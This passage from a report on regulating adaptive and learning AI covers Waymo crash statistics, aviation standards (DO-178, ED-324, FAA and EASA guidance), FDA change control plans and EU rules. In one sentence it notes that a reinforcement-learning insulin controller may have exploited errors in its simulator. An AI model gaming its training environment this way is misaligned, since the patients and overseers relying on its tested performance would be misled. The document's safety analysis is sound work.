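These differences are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison could still be unfair. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it shows the effect of replacing present-day traffic, not how Waymo compares with an attentive driver. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day. Its cars sometimes travel with nobody inside who could be injured, but airbag crashes, which do not depend on having a passenger, fell by the same proportion.

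The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash and judged whether an ordinary driver would have reported it to the police. They found a crash rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles. By the same calculation, the interval is roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The judgements were subjective, though at least two of the three researchers had to agree on every case, and the mileage came from Waymo.

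In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. It was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Waymo also gives extra weight to dense districts, where human drivers crash more often, which may explain part of the gap.

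Raw federal crash counts cannot replace these studies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, and that Waymo is the only company studied that publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate. A crash type's share of the total can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crash types, notes in its review of earlier work that a type whose rate falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share. A type can also become a larger share while its rate falls, if the total falls by more. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and 17 per cent of those expected from human drivers, although Waymo has about half as many of them per mile as human drivers would be expected to have.

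### Severe events that are still too rare to bound

Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would average 2.7 over 271 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 7 per cent chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance. The three crashes in the category of serious injury or death cannot support a claim about deaths alone.

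Results for single cities are even less conclusive. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.9 crashes with serious injury or death over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta. Waymo had none, but at the human crash rate that would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time.

The comparison excludes freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Waymo restricted freeway driving in spring 2026 after problems at construction zones, and NHTSA (2026) records that Waymo began a software update on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. In November Waymo recalled 4,488 cars after 11 entered closed freeway lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime. The two recalls may or may not share a cause. Withdrawing cars from a type of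 road is safer than keeping them there while waiting for a patch, but it also prevents the company from collecting the driving data that would show whether the patch works.

The statistics are least useful for estimating the risk of a bad update that reaches every car. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, and the intervals above assume that crashes are independent, but a serious fault in a new release would cause many crashes. The sample size for estimating how often releases contain such a fault is the number of releases, not the number of miles. If a company had sent out 50 releases without a catastrophe, it could claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 6 per cent of releases would cause one.

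## Rules for systems that change after approval

When a company updates its whole fleet, it replaces the version that the approval evidence covered. A regulator can require a learned component to stay frozen, allow changes within limits agreed beforehand, or let the component keep learning in service. Civil aviation regulators are starting with frozen models, and the US medical device regulator lets companies plan changes in advance. European product law leaves some room for continued learning.

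### What DO-178 asks for

Most certified flight software follows DO-178, a standard from RTCA, a private association of aeronautical organisations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts it as a way to show that software is fit to fly. Developers must produce plans, requirements, code, tests and records that link them together. The amount of evidence required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety).

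The tests must also exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up. At Level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reviewed 25 topics in DO-178B, the version then in force, and judged 6 of them harder for controllers that learn in flight. The four central ones are the performance requirements, the software requirements in general, the verification plan and the test cases. The other two, the certification plan and the software life cycle records, are harder partly because of those four.

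Requirements for a conventional controller use established measures such as gain margin. For example, an engineer can require that the gain could double before the aircraft became unstable, and then test for it. In a learning controller, the margin changes as the weights change, so NASA's engineers held the F-15 network's weights at their average to measure it. Requirements for a learning controller would also have to state how fast it must learn, after what damage, and how badly the aircraft may fly in the meantime.

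Engineers usually avoid this problem with gain scheduling. They choose fixed settings for each combination of speed, altitude and aircraft configuration, test each set, and let the computer pick one in flight. Ten speeds and ten altitudes require 100 sets. If each of five control surfaces could also have lost between 0 and 90 per cent of its effectiveness, in steps of 10 percentage points, there would be 10 million combinations. Jacklin argues that damage has no finite list of cases, so designers turn to learning for the situations that are hardest to test.

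Test cases are also difficult because faster learning tends to make the aircraft oscillate. Jacklin reports that engineers can usually find a good compromise between learning speed and oscillation only in detailed simulation. Practical fixes, such as switching off learning when the error is small, are hard to verify by analysis. The F-15's dead zones, one such fix, turned out to be too large for a damaged aircraft.

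Some developers replied that they could satisfy every DO-178B guideline with existing methods. Jacklin agrees that they could write the documents, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether a test plan for a learning controller is good enough. The FAA and its designated engineers have to judge that, and they had no earlier approval to use as a comparison because no adaptive system of this kind had been certified for civil airspace.

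### Specified and verified before operation

Later studies traced the difficulty to an assumption underlying the standard. Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues wrote in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA, that civil certification assumes people can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues identified the same assumption in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), an FAA-sponsored study.

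Wilkinson and colleagues found it extremely difficult to decide how far DO-178C, the current version, applies to adaptive systems in general. They could decide this for a particular system, so they assessed how adaptation in an example controller affects each of the standard's objectives. They also concluded that engineers have to start with the whole system. This makes sense because a software test can show that a learning rule runs as written, but not that the aircraft stays flyable while the weights change.

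In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) proposed a more fundamental change, in which developers would write safety cases instead of following a standard that specifies the evidence to produce, such as DO-178B. Software tools would check the reasoning in these cases for hidden flaws. Such standards work well in a conservative field, where each edition can include lessons from earlier systems, but in a fast-moving field experience accumulates too slowly.

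Rushby would also derive monitors from the safety case and use them to decide when a system may enter an adaptive mode. A conventional controller could then fly the healthy aircraft, and learning would start only when a monitor found that something had changed. Some of these monitors would be simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that there is a real chance they contain no faults at all. In that case

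P(undetected error) ≤ P(component errs) × P(monitor is imperfect)

If the component errs once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor has any fault, the chance of an undetected error is at most one in 100,000 per demand. Multiplying the two figures is safe because whether the monitor has a fault does not vary between situations, as an ordinary miss rate does. The bound also already allows for a faulty monitor missing every error. Engineers still need evidence for the 1 per cent figure, and a proof can provide some, but only for the condition they wrote down.

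### Learned and learning AI

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (FAA, 2024), first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI stays under the designer's direct control, while learning AI adapts in its operating environment. The FAA wants a different method of assurance for each.

The FAA is cautious because learning systems may adapt for the worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. JDA Solutions' *FAA's ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future* points out that nobody can approve each version of a system that keeps changing, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. According to flyingforaliving's *Static vs. Dynamic*, the FAA expects that work to remain in a discovery phase for more than three years, which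 would mean until at least August 2027.

For learned AI, the FAA is working from individual applications. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the first application, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaced a calculation that needed far more computing. Collins documented the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could satisfy its rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. The function is also an easy case because it is at Level D and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

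Bezzecchi and colleagues explain why traditional tests reveal little about a neural network. The same few lines of code run for every neuron, so a single test can execute all of them and reach 100 per cent coverage. The weights that determine the network's behaviour also have no readable link to a requirement. In 2008, Jacklin did not count tracing behaviour to requirements among the harder topics, and it may not be one for a hand-written learning rule with a few weights.

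The FAA wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. These measurements should suit periodic updates fairly well because a company can repeat them on each new version.

### What European aviation rules cover so far

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and it will not accept any in items at Level A or B. The computer that runs the model must also match the one validated for certification. If the manufacturer changes that computer, someone has to work out which evidence needs repeating.

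EASA (2026) divides AI in aviation by the part people play:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Assists a person |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under a person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

These levels measure how autonomous a system is, not whether its model changes, so a model at any level could be frozen or could learn from every flight.

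In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends it first for the areas of aviation that the Act names. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI to follow. Those categories do not show whether the proposal covers online learning, because a system could do supervised learning, which means learning from labelled examples, either before delivery or in flight.

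Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's guidance is developing faster than its rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper for comment. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

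Rules that include reinforcement learning do not necessarily allow learning in flight. The insulin controller in the sepsis section learned by trial and error in a simulator, and a developer can freeze such a controller before anyone uses it. The new difficulty is gathering evidence for approval, because testers have no set of correct answers to compare against and must judge whole sequences of actions. The controller may also have exploited errors in its simulator.

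### A joint standard for frozen models

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. It adds a development path for data and training to the existing one for aircraft systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it draws partly on AMLAS and UL 4600, so some of the thinking behind safety cases has reached aviation through a standard.

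The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only non-adaptive models trained on labelled examples, at Level C or below. The committee says it excluded online learning to limit risk. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or not. On this view, a retrained model is another piece of software that needs its own evidence.

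The standard, ED-324, is behind schedule. The committee was aiming for June 2026, and the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of how reinforcement learning would fit is due in June 2027. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for the rules it has to write under the AI Act. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the resulting model.

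This first issue does not cover an aircraft's most critical functions, even if the model is frozen. It would not have covered the F-15's learning network, both because the network learned in flight and because it could affect whether the aircraft stayed controllable.

Aviation's procedures are also poorly suited to periodic updates. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, where developers train, test and retrain repeatedly, and aviation's process, where each phase must finish before the next begins. Repeating that process for every retraining would discourage small improvements.

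### A plan for changes, approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company that applies to sell a medical device include in its application a predetermined change control plan, which describes how the company intends to change the device later. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

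The guidance divides the plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company lists the specific changes it expects to make, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at particular hospitals.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The protocol includes the pass marks, which the company sets before it sees any results.
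- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how several changes might affect each other.

In a hypothetical example, a device reads vital signs and laboratory results and alerts a nurse to possible sepsis. Its plan allows one retraining a year on new records, with the same inputs and use. Each new version must detect at least 65 per cent of septic patients, with 95 per cent confidence, and raise no more false alarms than the original.

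After the first year, the company tests a retrained version on 400 septic patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It detects 292 of them, or 73 per cent, with an interval from about 69 to 77 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is also acceptable, the change is within the plan and the company can release the new version. If the model had detected only 270, or 67.5 per cent, the lower end of the interval would have been 63 per cent, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

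Suppose a hospital wants the device to order antibiotics automatically when the score is high. The model would be identical, but the device would start a treatment instead of informing a nurse. This changes the device's intended use, so it is outside the plan and the company would need a new authorisation. The FDA's test therefore covers a change in the surrounding system that comparing model files would not reveal.

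If the plan's pass mark let each version's detection rate fall up to 2 percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could lower the rate from 73 to 63 per cent without breaking a rule. Comparing each version with the original prevents this. Trying many candidates on the same test also makes it more likely that an inadequate one will pass by luck. If each inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the company tests 14 such models whose results are independent, the chance that at least one will pass is about 50 per cent.

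For a sepsis alert, the protocol also has to account for records that earlier alerts have changed, or it could reject a good model or approve a worse one. The company could plan for this by keeping a hold-out group, or at least by recording which patients the alerts affected.

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published five principles for predetermined change control plans. A plan should be narrow and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users and maintained throughout the product's life.

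### Self-evolving machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers industrial robots, forklifts and many other machines. It has special rules for machines whose behaviour changes through machine learning, and it requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For many other machines, the manufacturer can do the assessment itself.

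The Regulation does not ban such components. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. It must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

Under another rule, the manufacturer defines the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A warehouse robot could therefore learn a faster route, but it could not learn to stop closer to a person. NASA's F-15 had similar limits, which the network could not change.

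However, the Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could mean only components that keep changing in use, or more broadly any component whose behaviour came from training. A forklift with a frozen pedestrian detector needs an independent assessment under the broad reading but might not need one under the narrow reading, although a missed pedestrian is just as dangerous in either case.

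### Feedback loops and planned changes in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act deals with continued learning more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops that remain.

A sepsis model that a company retrains once a year may not count as a system that "continues to learn", yet it can spoil its own data in the same way. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* quotes another of the Act's provisions, which requires examining data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs. This rule concerns the training and test data, so it also applies to a frozen model.

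Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

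This is close to the FDA's plan, but the FDA specifies what a test protocol should contain, while the Act leaves most of that to standards and assessors. A provider could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost any retraining would qualify, and it would be up to the assessor to catch this.

The AI Act applies differently to different products. Aviation and cars have their own legislation, which is to take the Act's requirements into account. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component of machinery is high-risk only if the product rules require an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation's unclear term "self-evolving" therefore also affects how the AI Act applies. If the term excludes a frozen detector, that detector may also fall outside the Act's high-risk requirements.

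The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. Its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Frozen, bounded or still learning

The rules differ most in what they allow after the first approval:

| Rules | Learning in service | Planned updates |
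|---|---|---|
| FAA and EASA, initial approvals | Not accepted yet | Case by case |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Excluded | New evidence for the new model |
| FDA change control plan | Possible if the plan describes and tests it | Allowed without a new application |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Allowed within fixed safety limits | Depends on the effect on safety |
| EU AI Act | Allowed if the provider controls feedback loops | No new assessment if planned in advance |

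The statistical case for freezing the component is strong. If 1,000 aircraft carry the same model and each flies 3,000 hours a year, they produce 3 million hours of evidence about that model a year. If each aircraft's model learns separately, there are soon 1,000 models with at most 3,000 hours each, and engineers can infer little about the others from a fault in one. Investigators can also reproduce an accident more easily if they know exactly which model was running.

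But forbidding or delaying updates can allow failures that a corrected model would prevent. Suppose a fleet operates for a million hours a month, its current model causes 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and a corrected one would cause 2. A six-month approval would then lead to 48 more dangerous failures than deploying the corrected model immediately.

Releasing the correction at once also carries a risk. Suppose it might contain a new fault that the six-month review would certainly find, but that would otherwise cause 500 failures before the company withdrew the update. Immediate release is safer on average if the chance of such a fault is below 48/500, or 9.6 per cent. Usually nobody knows that chance, and Waymo's release of August 2025 shows that an ordinary update can introduce a fault of this kind. A staged release changes the calculation more than a longer review does. If a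 tenth of the fleet receives the update first, the same fault causes about 50 failures instead of 500.

A frozen model can also become less safe because its surroundings change. Some hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model, which was stable but not good, for years after a better one was available. This risk is the main argument for bounded change, which seems the best answer for most of the cases here. It lets testers examine each version and lets a company correct known faults without starting again. Its weakness is that the plan protects only what is measured. An average pass mark, for example, would have hidden SMIRK's problem with the construction worker.

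The case for learning in service is strongest where conditions change faster than anyone can approve an update, as when a pilot with a damaged tail cannot wait for a retrained controller. Jacklin accepts that a military operator over restricted airspace might tolerate some failures of a controller that learns in flight, but that a commercial airline would not. The F-15's limiter suggests that a regulator might one day approve such a controller if there were proof that the aircraft would survive anything the network commands within its limits. That proof would be much harder than the calculation behind the limiter, because the limiter still let through some oscillations. A compromise would be to allow learning only after damage and to discard the new weights after landing, so that every healthy aircraft still flew the approved version.

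### Frozen models that still change the system

Rules based only on whether a component is still learning can miss systems that adapt while their models stay frozen. In the one-tenth-scale robot car, a frozen language model changes the controller's limits, and in POLARIS, one frozen model rewrites another's instructions. All of these models could be classified as "learned" AI because their weights no longer change.

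The older definition, from Wilkinson and colleagues, is better on this point. They call a system adaptive if it changes its behaviour through active feedback when the system or its environment changes, which covers the robot car whether or not its weights change. The FAA's definition is less clear. It distinguishes algorithms under the designer's direct control from those that adapt in operation, and a language model that carries forward a growing text history arguably fits both descriptions in part.

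Some rules still apply to such models. The first issue of ED-324 covers only models trained on labelled examples, so it would not offer a language model an easy route to approval. The FDA's guidance on changes would not necessarily apply when an approved device retunes itself as designed, because nobody has modified the device. The original application therefore has to include evidence for every setting the device can reach. The Machinery Regulation's rule on settings comes closest to addressing the problem, because it forbids hazardous changes to the safety limits whether or not the component making the changes is still learning.

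EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what decision or action an AI system may influence and what the boundaries of its intended operation are. An approval could turn the answers into conditions. For a full-size version of the robot car, the approval would list the permitted range of every penalty and limit, including the smallest margin from the road's edge, and how quickly each may change. Widening any range would then count as a change that needs new evidence, even if the language model stayed the same.
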